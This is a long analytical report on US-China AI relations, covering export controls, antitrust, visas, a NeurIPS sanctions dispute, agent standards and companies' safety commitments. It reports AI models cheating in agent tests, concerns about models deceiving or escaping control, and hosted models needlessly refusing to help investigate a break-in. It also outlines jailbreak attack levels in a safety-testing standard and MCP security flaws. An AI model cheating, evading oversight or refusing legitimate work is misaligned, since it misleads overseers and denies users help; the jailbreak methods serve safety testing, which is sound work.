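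After Huawei was added to the Entity List in 2019, some American companies held back from technical standards meetings that Huawei attended, because a proposal made there might count as an export. In 2020 the bureau allowed companies to share certain technology with Huawei for standards work, and in 2022 it extended the permission to the rest of the Entity List. The permission covers less sensitive technology when the participants intend to publish the resulting standard. For example, an American engineer can explain to a Huawei colleague how two AI agents should identify each other, but cannot use the meeting to share a restricted chip design.

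China also controls exports of knowledge. In 2020 it added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm.

Fear of breaking the rules stops people from having conversations that the rules allow. Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that colleagues worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university, although a talk on published work would normally be exempt. A professor at another American university, who does only public research, said that everyone "tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". This is rational for an individual scientist, who loses little by cancelling a talk but could lose a career to an investigation.

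### Can competitors agree to slow down?

Antitrust law would matter if an American and a Chinese company agreed to delay training a dangerous model, though export controls might not. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output.

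Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this because a defendant may not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself harms the public. Companies that agreed to pause because racing is dangerous would be arguing much the same thing. A common safety test that each model must pass before release would be easier to defend, since courts usually judge product standards by the rule of reason.

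The law still allows a company to slow down alone. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them, because US courts protect joint appeals to the government even when that law would reduce competition.

Sharing safety information is less legally risky than agreeing to pause. In 2014 the two US antitrust agencies said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law, because such information is technical and differs from prices or business plans. By the same reasoning, a laboratory could probably warn a competitor about a new way around its safeguards. Also sharing its next model's release date would be riskier, because the competitor could use the date to plan its own launch or prices. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, which helps explain why the Frontier Model Forum's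 director asked Congress for clearer guidance.

A pact with a Chinese company would also have to comply with China's Anti-Monopoly Law, which forbids competitors to agree to limit output or the development of new technology. The law can exempt agreements that improve technology, unify standards or serve the public interest. Both countries apply their antitrust laws to agreements made abroad that affect their own markets. Beijing seems unlikely to readily exempt a pause, since it called the American industry's own slowdown proposal fearmongering, according to Stan.

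### Visas, exit bans and the 100 researchers

Chinese researchers can have trouble entering the United States and, increasingly, leaving China. A 2020 presidential proclamation bars graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. The Trump administration has since tightened visas for international students generally and begun revoking those of Chinese students with government ties, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

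Some of the pressure comes from enforcement rather than the visa rules. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing visas, and prosecutions of Chinese scientists that often collapsed on closer examination. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

China's restrictions apply to people who are still in the country. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were advising leading AI founders and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Park reports that by May 2026 some prominent staff at private companies needed government approval for any trip abroad. Beijing had long found universities and state laboratories easier to control, so the change matters most for companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. One of their engineers might need China's permission to leave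 and US permission to enter before attending a safety workshop in California.

These restrictions have not led to a mass return of Chinese researchers who were already in the United States. Of the 100 whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed from 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025: 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. More than half of those at companies worked for seven of the largest American technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

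The study classifies institutions by where they are headquartered, so someone who moved from Seattle to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would still count among the 87. Few people are likely to have done that, but the figure is a slightly better measure of how many still work for American employers than of how many still live in the United States.

The bigger change may be among people who came to the United States after 2019 or never came at all. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University had become very hard to find. Some established researchers have also left. Yao Shunyu moved from OpenAI to Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist. At the 2025 NeurIPS conference, ByteDance, Ant Group and other Chinese companies had stands to recruit graduates of American universities.

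### What happened at NeurIPS 2026

The dispute over the 2026 NeurIPS conference shows that an organisation can forbid more than the law does. A foundation in California runs the conference, so it must obey US sanctions. In a handbook published on 23 March, it said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

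The trouble lay in how the handbook defined "sanctioned". It linked to a broad government database that combines lists with very different legal effects.

| List | Who keeps it | What it mainly restricts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Sending goods, software or unpublished technology to the organisation | Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Treasury | Buying and selling the company's securities | Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii |
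| SDN list | Treasury | Almost all dealings, including services | Drug traffickers, terrorist groups |

Only the SDN list comes close to a ban on providing services. The Entity List does not stop a conference from reviewing a paper intended for publication, and a ban on buying Huawei's securities does not apply to peer review. The handbook treated all the lists alike, so it excluded companies that the law allowed to take part and appeared to exclude researchers elsewhere who had written papers with them.

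Even the SDN list does not bar all academic exchange, because US sanctions law protects the exchange of publications. In 2004 the Treasury told the engineering body IEEE that it could review and edit papers from embargoed countries without a licence. In May 2019 IEEE made a mistake similar to that of the NeurIPS organisers when it barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers. It dropped the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

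The China Computer Federation quickly called for a boycott of NeurIPS, and some Chinese researchers turned down invitations to help run the review process. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend. It said it would spend the money on Chinese conferences or on foreign ones that respected Chinese academics. Its funding programmes would also stop counting NeurIPS papers as research results, The Standard reports.

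That same day the organisers narrowed the rule to the SDN list and apologised, saying they had never meant to go beyond their legal duties. Huawei and SenseTime could submit papers again, but the association kept its policy on NeurIPS papers.

The papers were due in May, so researchers had about six weeks to decide whether to submit. One scientist who had helped to run earlier reviews told The Wire China that many colleagues would not, because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" in China and damage their careers. Another was undecided because his co-authors worked in several countries and had different interests. An American mistake had also given Chinese scientific bodies a good argument for a Chinese alternative, and they began asking the organisers of domestic AI conferences how to compete better.

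It is too early to say how many Chinese researchers boycotted the conference, which takes place in Sydney in December. The 2025 meeting drew about 25,000 people and 21,575 submissions, of which reviewers accepted 5,290, according to KrASIA. Tsinghua University had more authors of accepted papers than any other institution, ahead of Google. Submissions had grown by 38 per cent in a year, so the total for 2026 could rise even if many Chinese scientists joined the boycott. A fall in Tsinghua's share of the papers would be better evidence that the boycott had worked.

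## Have US and Chinese companies agreed on technical standards?

US and Chinese companies have begun to share standards for connecting AI agents, mainly because Chinese companies adopted American designs. They agree much less on how to test whether a model is safe. US export rules make an exception for most standards work, so the law is not the main obstacle.

### Why competitors write standards together

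Nand Mulchandani, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who was also the CIA's first chief technology officer, thinks incompatible American and Chinese AI standards would leave both countries worse off. Customers get more out of a product that works with other companies' products. When Zhu interviewed him for the state newspaper China Daily, Mulchandani gave the example of mobile roaming, which works because networks in different countries follow the same protocols.

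Companies that work together on a standard can still fight over what goes into it. The company whose design wins has products ready first and may collect patent fees from the others. In 2016, the companies writing the 5G standard had to choose a method for repairing data damaged in transmission, and Qualcomm and Huawei backed different ones. The group chose Qualcomm's method for the data itself and Huawei's for the control signals that manage the connection. This gave each company a part of the standard, but supporting two methods is more work than supporting one.

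### How a proposal becomes a standard

Anyone can propose a technical standard, but most proposals never become one. A proposal becomes a standard when an organisation's members approve a text and publish it. The standard is adopted when companies build it into their products, or when customers and regulators start to ask for it. The 2018 appeal for common standards at Half Moon Bay apparently remained a proposal, while companies adopted the MLPerf speed tests.

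The formal route to a shared standard is slow. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write AI standards together, a national standards body can propose a project. If enough countries support it and offer experts, those experts write a draft, and the countries comment and vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

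In open-source projects, a company often publishes some code, developers start using it, and a foundation takes it over after it has become popular.

### Who wrote the 2024 security standards?

In September 2024 the Chinese companies Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu joined Microsoft, Google and Meta to develop a security standard for large language models, according to GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*. The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), a Geneva-based group, published the standard. WDTA began in 2023 "under a United Nations framework", but it is not a UN agency, and governments have no duty to follow its standards.

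The September standard covers the supply chain, meaning everything that goes into a model from training to maintenance. *Large language model security requirements for supply chain*, a summary by the security vendor Precize, lists a "bill of materials" for each model among the main ideas. This is a list of the model's components, including its training data. If someone discovers that an attacker has tampered with a dataset, a company can use these lists to find every model it trained on that data.

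It is less clear whether the six companies wrote the standard. AntTech's *WDTA Releases First International Standard for Large‑Model Supply‑Chain Security*, Ant Group's own account, credits "experts from" Ant, Microsoft, Google, Meta and other organisations. Experts can contribute to a standard without their employers approving it or promising to follow it.

A list of authors for the September standard is hard to find, but there is one for a related standard that the World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA) published five months earlier. *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024) lists 17 lead authors, all of whom worked for Ant Group. An OpenAI employee and an Anthropic employee were two of the working group's three co-chairs, and the 13 reviewers included people from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. The acknowledgments misspell Anthropic as "Anthorphic", which suggests that nobody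 at Anthropic checked the final text closely. The standard involved contact between employees of competing companies, but that falls well short of an agreement between the companies.

### What the April standard tests

The testing method measures how often people can trick a finished model into producing harmful content. It divides attacks into four levels by how much the attacker knows and suggests a weight for each.

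| Attack | What the attacker has | Example | Weight for a closed model | Weight for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, random | No special knowledge | Asking ordinary questions in many different ways | 40% | 40% |
| L2, blind-box | Knowledge of common tricks | Telling the model to play a character with no rules | 40% | 40% |
| L3, black-box | The model's replies, or a similar open model | Rewriting a request after each refusal | 20% | 10% |
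| L4, white-box | The model's weights | Calculating which text is most likely to make it comply | 0% | 10% |

A tester uses at least 1,000 questions and calculates the share that produced harmful content at each level. Suppose a closed model fails on 2 per cent of L1 attacks, 10 per cent of L2 and 30 per cent of L3. Its weighted failure rate is 0.8 + 4 + 6, or 10.8 per cent. Subtracting that from 100 gives a score of 89.2, which is rated "good", while scores above 90 are "outstanding".

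That scale is generous. Ant's authors write that attacks typically succeed between 1 and 10 per cent of the time, so a typical model would score between 90 and 99 and get the top rating. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of working, 20 attempts would give about an 88 per cent chance of at least one success.

The score also does not measure usefulness. A model that refused every question would get 100, because testers record refusals separately and subtract nothing for needless ones. Hugging Face's staff had this problem in July 2026, when hosted models refused to help them investigate a break-in.

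What counts as harmful would be the hardest question for an American and a Chinese company to agree on, and the standard gives no uniform definition because laws and cultures differ. In one of its sample attacks, the attacker first claims that a government is corrupt, then asks how to build "a more harmonious society". A tester in Beijing might count a frank answer as a failure where a tester in San Francisco would not. Leaving the definition open probably made the standard easier to agree on, but two companies can follow the same method and get scores that can't be compared.

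### Does anyone use the WDTA standards?

In 2025, WDTA added a test for AI agents, the fourth part of what TechNode Global's *WDTA Sets a New Global Benchmark for Single AI Agent Safety Testing* calls a "certification suite". Ant Group led the work with Tsinghua University and the state-owned operator China Telecom, according to AntTech's *What Is the New AI Agent Safety Testing Standard*. More than 20 institutions helped write the test, but none of the three that led the work was American.

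There is little evidence that companies have adopted the WDTA tests. Ant may well use the ones its own engineers wrote. The large American developers publish safety results with their new models, but they choose the tests themselves and do not usually report a WDTA rating.

A voluntary standard from Geneva is less likely to change what Chinese developers do than China's national standard for generative AI, which took effect in November 2025, because their own regulators back the national standard. Even so, CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that the stricter parts are enforceable while Chinese companies are competing so hard.

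### What a shared agent protocol does

Standards for AI agents have spread much further. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024 to connect AI models to other software.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a meeting. The calendar company runs a program, called a server, that offers the calendar's functions through MCP. The agent's app connects to the server and gets a list of tools, such as "find a free time" and "move an event", and the information each one needs. The model picks a tool and fills in the details. The app then sends the request to the server, which moves the meeting and returns the result.

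Connecting ten agents to 50 services could take 500 separate connectors without a shared protocol, but only 60 implementations with one, because each agent and each service needs to support the protocol just once. This is true regardless of who made the model.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google developed, lets one agent give work to another. An agent publishes a card describing its abilities, and a second agent can read it, send a task and follow the task's progress. A Chinese company's shopping agent could use A2A to arrange a delivery with an American company's agent, if both companies allowed it.

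Companies can also put safety limits on these connections. A summary of technical articles from the Agentic AI Foundation, the American-led body that now oversees both protocols, mentions narrow permissions, human approval, logs of what an agent intended to do, and repeated access checks. The calendar company could let an agent read events but not delete them, and require the user's approval before the agent invites anyone new.

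MCP has also created a security problem. Normally a developer registers an app with a service in advance, so each side knows the other. MCP lets apps and services connect without knowing each other, and an attacker can trick a user into giving access to the wrong program. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) describes several proposed fixes, including published identity documents for apps, registries of trusted servers, and tests of whether software follows the rules.

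Even a well-designed protocol can't detect what an agent is trying to achieve, so an agent with permission to send email can send a fraudulent message using valid MCP. A protocol's limits also work only if companies switch them on and users pay attention to what they are approving.

### Who runs the Agentic AI Foundation?

The Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The new foundation's first three projects came from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). One of them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), already had more than 10,000 servers, according to Campus Technology's *Newly Launched Agentic AI Foundation Brings Together Tech Giants* (2025). Alibaba and Baidu had added MCP to their developer platforms in April 2025, so Chinese companies were using the standard before they had any formal say in it.

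The Chinese companies Huawei and Lenovo joined the Agentic AI Foundation in February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Alibaba followed in August and Ant Group in October, when the foundation had 305 members by its own count. NIST, the US standards agency, joined as a non-voting associate member in the same quarter.

The Chinese companies in the Agentic AI Foundation are all in the Gold tier, which costs $200,000 a year. The top tier, Platinum, costs $350,000 and guarantees a seat on the governing board, but it is limited to eight companies and is full. All eight are American: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each also appoints one member of the technical committee that reviews new projects. Gold members elect a shared board representative, and an executive of the Canadian company Shopify took that seat in January.

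Chinese members can still contribute code, propose working groups and chair them. The technical committee records its meetings, and anyone can watch. In September, members met in Shanghai before the foundation's China conference to share work on agents and safety. But an American company that opposes a Chinese proposal starts with far more votes.

The Agentic AI Foundation accepted four more projects on 22 October 2026, including one each from OpenAI and Alibaba. OpenAI's Open Responses is a common format for the messages between an application and a model. According to the foundation, a developer can write an application once and run it on models from different providers with little translation. That makes it easier for a customer to leave OpenAI for a cheaper Chinese model. OpenAI also benefits, because the format comes from its own product and competitors have to adapt to its design.

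Alibaba's OpenSandbox gives agents an isolated place to run code, which limits the damage a mistake or attack can do to the rest of a company's systems. *阿里巴巴智能体沙箱进入AAIF体系，成中国首个被收录开源项目*, a Chinese business news item from TMTPost, reports that OpenSandbox is the first project led by a Chinese company to enter the foundation and expresses hope that it will become a global standard like MCP.

US and Chinese companies are still a long way from agreeing on technical standards. The foundation has agreed to host OpenSandbox, but other members don't have to use it. The October announcement lists Microsoft and several other companies as backers of OpenEnv, Hugging Face's project for training agents, but it lists no outside users of OpenSandbox. MCP Apps, an extension that displays forms and charts inside a conversation, is a better example of real adoption. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together,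 and both ChatGPT and Claude now support it. No American and Chinese developers are known to have built anything similar together through the foundation.

### IEEE, ISO/IEC and the ITU

The two sides have met for longer in the older standards bodies. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. An American organisation ran its secretariat, and its chairman, Wael William Diab, worked for Huawei.

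That committee wrote ISO/IEC 42001, probably the clearest example of an AI standard that both countries helped to write and then adopted. The standard, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI: who is responsible, how it assesses risks to people, and what records it keeps. Outside auditors can certify that a company follows it. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic have certificates, Chinese cloud companies advertise them, and China has issued the text as a national standard. Auditors check the company's procedures. A certificate does not mean that a particular model is safe, because the standard does not list forbidden abilities or set a pass mark for models.

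Google researchers introduced federated learning in 2016 as a way to train a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. WeBank, a Chinese online bank that Tencent helped found, led the group that wrote a guide to the method for IEEE, the engineering body that Helen Liang suggested as a partner in 2018. IEEE approved the guide as a standard in 2020.

Governments are the main members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), but companies can join and submit proposals. The ITU's initiative on AI agents is still at the proposal stage, but its co-chair, Debora Comparin, thinks Chinese and American firms can work with European partners on protocols and safeguards, according to People's Daily Online.

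### Does Chinese participation serve the state?

Critics worry that Chinese companies represent their government's interests in standards meetings, and there is some evidence for this. In 2018 Chinese internet users called Lenovo unpatriotic because it had supported Qualcomm's method in an early vote on 5G. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, publicly defended the company and called on Chinese businesses to unite. Nobody has shown that the government ordered the campaign against Lenovo, but such campaigns could make Chinese engineers more reluctant to vote for American designs.

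The state is also organising Chinese companies' work on agents. On 4 November 2026, 20 organisations launched a "self-discipline" pact at the Wuzhen Summit, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). A research institute under the industry ministry led the group, which included Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. The pact's eight measures include common standards for making agents work together. Huawei and Alibaba also belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, so the institute could use the pact to coordinate what they propose abroad, though there is no public evidence that it has.

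Technical standards matter more where countries adopt them as policy. Many developing countries base their rules on ITU standards because they lack the staff to write their own. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and surveillance. A company that shapes these standards can gain customers and make its idea of acceptable surveillance look normal.

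Supporters of taking part reply that companies that stay away let others write the rules. Washington in effect accepted this argument when it relaxed its export rules for standards meetings. Companies that attend can also object to proposals. At the ITU in 2019, Huawei and its partners proposed a redesign of the internet's basic protocols. Critics said it would make state control easier. Western governments and engineers opposed it, and the ITU did not adopt it.

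I think the reply is stronger than the objection in the case of the Agentic AI Foundation, where American companies hold every guaranteed seat. If the foundation expelled its Chinese members, they would still have the Wuzhen pact and a government that wants common standards for agents. WAICO might then help spread a separate Chinese protocol among its member states.

Companies should be more careful with shared code than with a shared text, because they run the code on their own machines. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered that a trusted volunteer had hidden a backdoor in xz, a compression tool found on many Linux systems. The volunteer's real identity is still unknown. Any company that installs OpenSandbox should have someone check the code and each update, as it should with code from OpenAI or Anthropic.

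## Have these exchanges changed how AI companies handle safety?

Huawei and Anthropic can support the same protocol for agents without agreeing on which models are too dangerous to release. Safety exchanges deal with that harder question. For an exchange to change how companies handle safety, people from both countries first have to agree on an idea, such as that developers should test before release whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Companies then have to promise in writing to run the test, run it, and act on a bad result.

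People from both countries meet often and agree on a good deal, and companies on both sides have signed similar promises. There is less evidence that these exchanges have changed how the companies handle safety. American and Chinese companies still handle it very differently, and when a company has changed its practice, a new law or a more capable model usually explains the change at least as well as contact with the other side does.

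### What do people agree on when they meet?

The Track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua initially focused on weapons. In Munich in February 2020, its members discussed human supervision of armed systems, and the Chinese team included two engineers from China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, according to CISS. Members took up frontier models as a separate subject at the Geneva meetings of 2023. China's large internet companies were absent, so they could learn only second-hand about anything the American labs explained of their safety work.

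In Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a participant in some later Track 2 talks says the two sides understood "AI safety" very differently. The Chinese mostly wanted to discuss American chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright, while the Americans wanted to discuss models that might deceive people or escape human control. Some Chinese experts asked why the United States should lead the conversation when it had no federal AI law, and the Americans pointed to California's law and existing consumer protection rules.

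American experts suggested starting with limits on what agents may do, biosecurity assessments and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Some Chinese experts worried that joint tests could become a way to gather intelligence. The worry has a technical basis, because testers who can examine a model's weights and training data may learn its developer's secrets. But if they can only send the model questions, they must trust much of what the developer says.

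The lists of topics have since become more similar. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, argued in May 2026 that a "sweeping cooperation framework" was unrealistic, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She preferred narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wanted the two countries to exchange evaluation and red-teaming methods, but said China would not accept rules that the United States had written alone.

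Senior scientists have gone further than policy experts in agreeing on particular dangers. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The group has met five times. The red lines of March 2024 came from its Beijing meeting, and in Venice that September it called on governments to prepare for AI emergencies. At its London meeting in April 2026, it warned that within a year people with limited technical skill could have some of the cyberattack abilities that only states have now.

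Singapore's government has brought company staff into a similar exercise. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which came out of a meeting in May, sets priorities for safety research. Its contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. They agreed, for instance, that researchers need tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and safeguards that users cannot easily remove from open-weight models.

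That is much broader participation by Chinese companies than in Geneva three years earlier. But a contributor may have sent in only a few comments, and a list of research topics doesn't bind anyone. The document also concludes that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with methods they already had. If so, getting companies to use existing methods will help more than agreeing on new ideas.

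Many of these exchanges also involve the same people. Russell co-founded the International Dialogues, helped steer the Singapore Consensus and grades AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, who helped organise the 2018 summit at Half Moon Bay, contributed to both the Singapore document and a safety report from the organisers of the Wuzhen Summit. Long acquaintance probably makes such meetings more useful, but the overlap also means that five joint statements are not independent evidence that the two countries agree.

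### Did the ideas reach China's rules and tests?

A shared idea may have influenced policy on emergency planning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) names Yao and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan among the signatories of the September 2024 call for AI emergency preparedness. Three months later TC260, a Chinese standards committee, published a draft guide to emergencies involving generative AI. In February 2025 China's new national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

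The order of events fits the idea that Chinese scientists took the proposal home. Xue has chaired a government expert committee on AI, so he had a way to pass it on. But China has had a national system for emergency planning since the early 2000s, and officials regularly add new dangers to it, so they could easily have added AI without the meeting in Venice.

The use of American safety tests in China is easier to trace. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that builds its own models, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add safeguards before continuing. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict its release or stop developing it.

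The framework recommends question sets such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, which American organisations wrote, to check whether a model is close to its thresholds for biological weapons. Google DeepMind used LAB-Bench on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and xAI used WMDP questions on Grok 4.1. Evaluators in both countries can therefore ask models some of the same questions. They did not need to meet to do this, because anyone can download both tests.

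### What did companies promise in Seoul, and what did they promise the AIIA?

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to decide in advance how much risk from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework, its policy for testing and handling dangerous abilities, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which was the only Chinese company.

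China's AIIA organised its own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments seven months after the Seoul summit. Seventeen Chinese companies signed, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance. In Zhang and colleagues' translation, they pledged to "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public" and to keep testing afterwards, with red-teaming and checks on whether a model behaves as its developer intends. They also promised "timely measures" to fix the problems they find.

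The two texts include much the same testing commitments but differ in what a company must do after a bad result. The AIIA commitments lack Seoul's risk thresholds and its promise to hold back a model. A company could discover that its model helps people make weapons, take some timely measures and release it anyway without clearly breaking its commitments. A Seoul signatory would have to show that the risk was below a threshold it had set for itself, though nobody enforces this.

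AIIA's members updated their commitments at WAIC in July 2025, and five more companies signed. Under the new text, signatories are to look more closely at how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. If so, the text would be closer to the Seoul commitments, but the phrase is vague enough that a company could interpret it in many other ways.

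AIIA's drafters could read the Seoul text online, and the resemblance between the two texts suggests they did. But the Chinese commitments added less than they seem to, because they partly repeated existing law. Since August 2023, China has required developers of many public AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release.

### How did American and Chinese companies act on their promises?

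The Seoul deadline probably led two American companies, Meta and xAI, to publish safety frameworks. Both published their first in February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. The commitments cannot explain the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023, or the one Google DeepMind published a few days before the summit. This is good evidence that a public deadline can work, but the British and South Korean governments organised the Seoul commitments, and nothing suggests that contact with Chinese companies influenced Meta or xAI.

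Z.ai had still not published a framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence up to that month. Seven experts graded nine companies, and their average grades are given as scores from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The table leaves out the French company Mistral, which, like Z.ai, signed in Seoul but published no framework. Mistral came last with 0.33.

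| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published framework | Dangerous abilities covered in published tests | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Biology, hacking, AI research, deception | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Biology, hacking, AI research, deception | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Biology, hacking, AI research, deception | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Biology, hacking, AI research, deception | 1.32 |
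| Z.ai | Yes | No | One hacking test, not presented as a risk assessment | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | None found | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Biology, hacking, deception | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | None found | 0.47 |

The most useful comparison is between Z.ai and Alibaba. Both are Chinese companies that publish strong models, but only Z.ai signed in Seoul. Their scores are almost identical, which suggests that signing didn't change Z.ai's practice much. The graders even gave companies without a framework a little credit for having signed safety commitments. However, two companies are a tiny sample, and Z.ai might have scored lower if it had never taken part.

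Z.ai is also more open to foreign safety groups than other Chinese developers. It was the only one of the three to answer the institute's survey. In October 2025, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. No leader of the other eight companies signed it. The letter does not require Z.ai to test its own models, though, and the company's grade fell from D in the winter 2025 index to D− in the summer 2026 index.

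The hacking test in the table is CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Anthropic uses it to judge how dangerous a model is, whereas Z.ai published GLM-5's score of 43.2 per cent as an achievement. Z.ai's technical report does not discuss how criminals might use this ability.

### How fair are the ratings?

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, and its graders mostly judge companies on what they publish. This favours American companies, which often explain their safety policies in public, over Chinese ones that report to a regulator. The institute tried to correct for this by giving its seven graders a summary of Chinese rules, and one grader, Zeng Yi, runs a safety institute in Beijing. The Future of Life Institute also admits that when a company says little about safety, it often cannot tell whether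 the company is doing little.

DeepSeek may be doing more safety testing than it publishes. According to Zhang and colleagues, it has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but has not released the results. Such tests could improve DeepSeek's own decisions, but other companies and outside researchers cannot check or learn from them.

The gap is also smaller when graders look at how models behave. Alibaba and Z.ai got a C− for current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy and real incidents, while Meta got a D− and xAI an F. The graders found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than they had expected. Much of the Chinese companies' low overall score comes from weak governance and missing frameworks and tests.

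More recent results also point to large differences within each country. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst in a comparison of how AI agents behave. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so this probably counts against several of them. But Gray Swan, the security start-up that runs the tracker, found that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in only 0.8 per cent.

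Meanwhile, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), a report on the same index. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing in light of what competitors were doing.

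This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which contains no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. It also makes Chinese behaviour matter more to American policy. By mid-2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had said they would support slowing down if leading companies in several countries, including China, did so together and could verify it. The Future of Life Institute points out that neither had defined what would trigger such a pause or who would judge it.

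### Do Chinese labs listen to China's safety institutes?

Graylin and colleagues published accounts by two visitors to WAIC in July 2026 who came away with different impressions of Chinese safety work. One of them, Alvin Wang Graylin, found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. He heard that regulators mainly mean security and control of information when they talk about safety, that they pay less attention to biological or chemical misuse, and that the labs rarely think about losing control of a model.

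Paul Triolo saw a growing network of specialists who do study those dangers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, which puts models through hundreds of tests. Tsinghua University works on international evaluation standards, and Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has a set of tests that covers catastrophic risks. Many of these bodies work together in the China AI Safety and Development Association.

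Both accounts can be right, because Graylin is describing companies and Triolo is mostly describing the people who evaluate them. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand access to an Alibaba or DeepSeek model before release, or that its results automatically affect a regulator's decision. The lab also builds its own models, so a company might hesitate to give it an unreleased one. Evaluators in Shanghai could therefore adopt ideas from foreign workshops without changing what DeepSeek releases.

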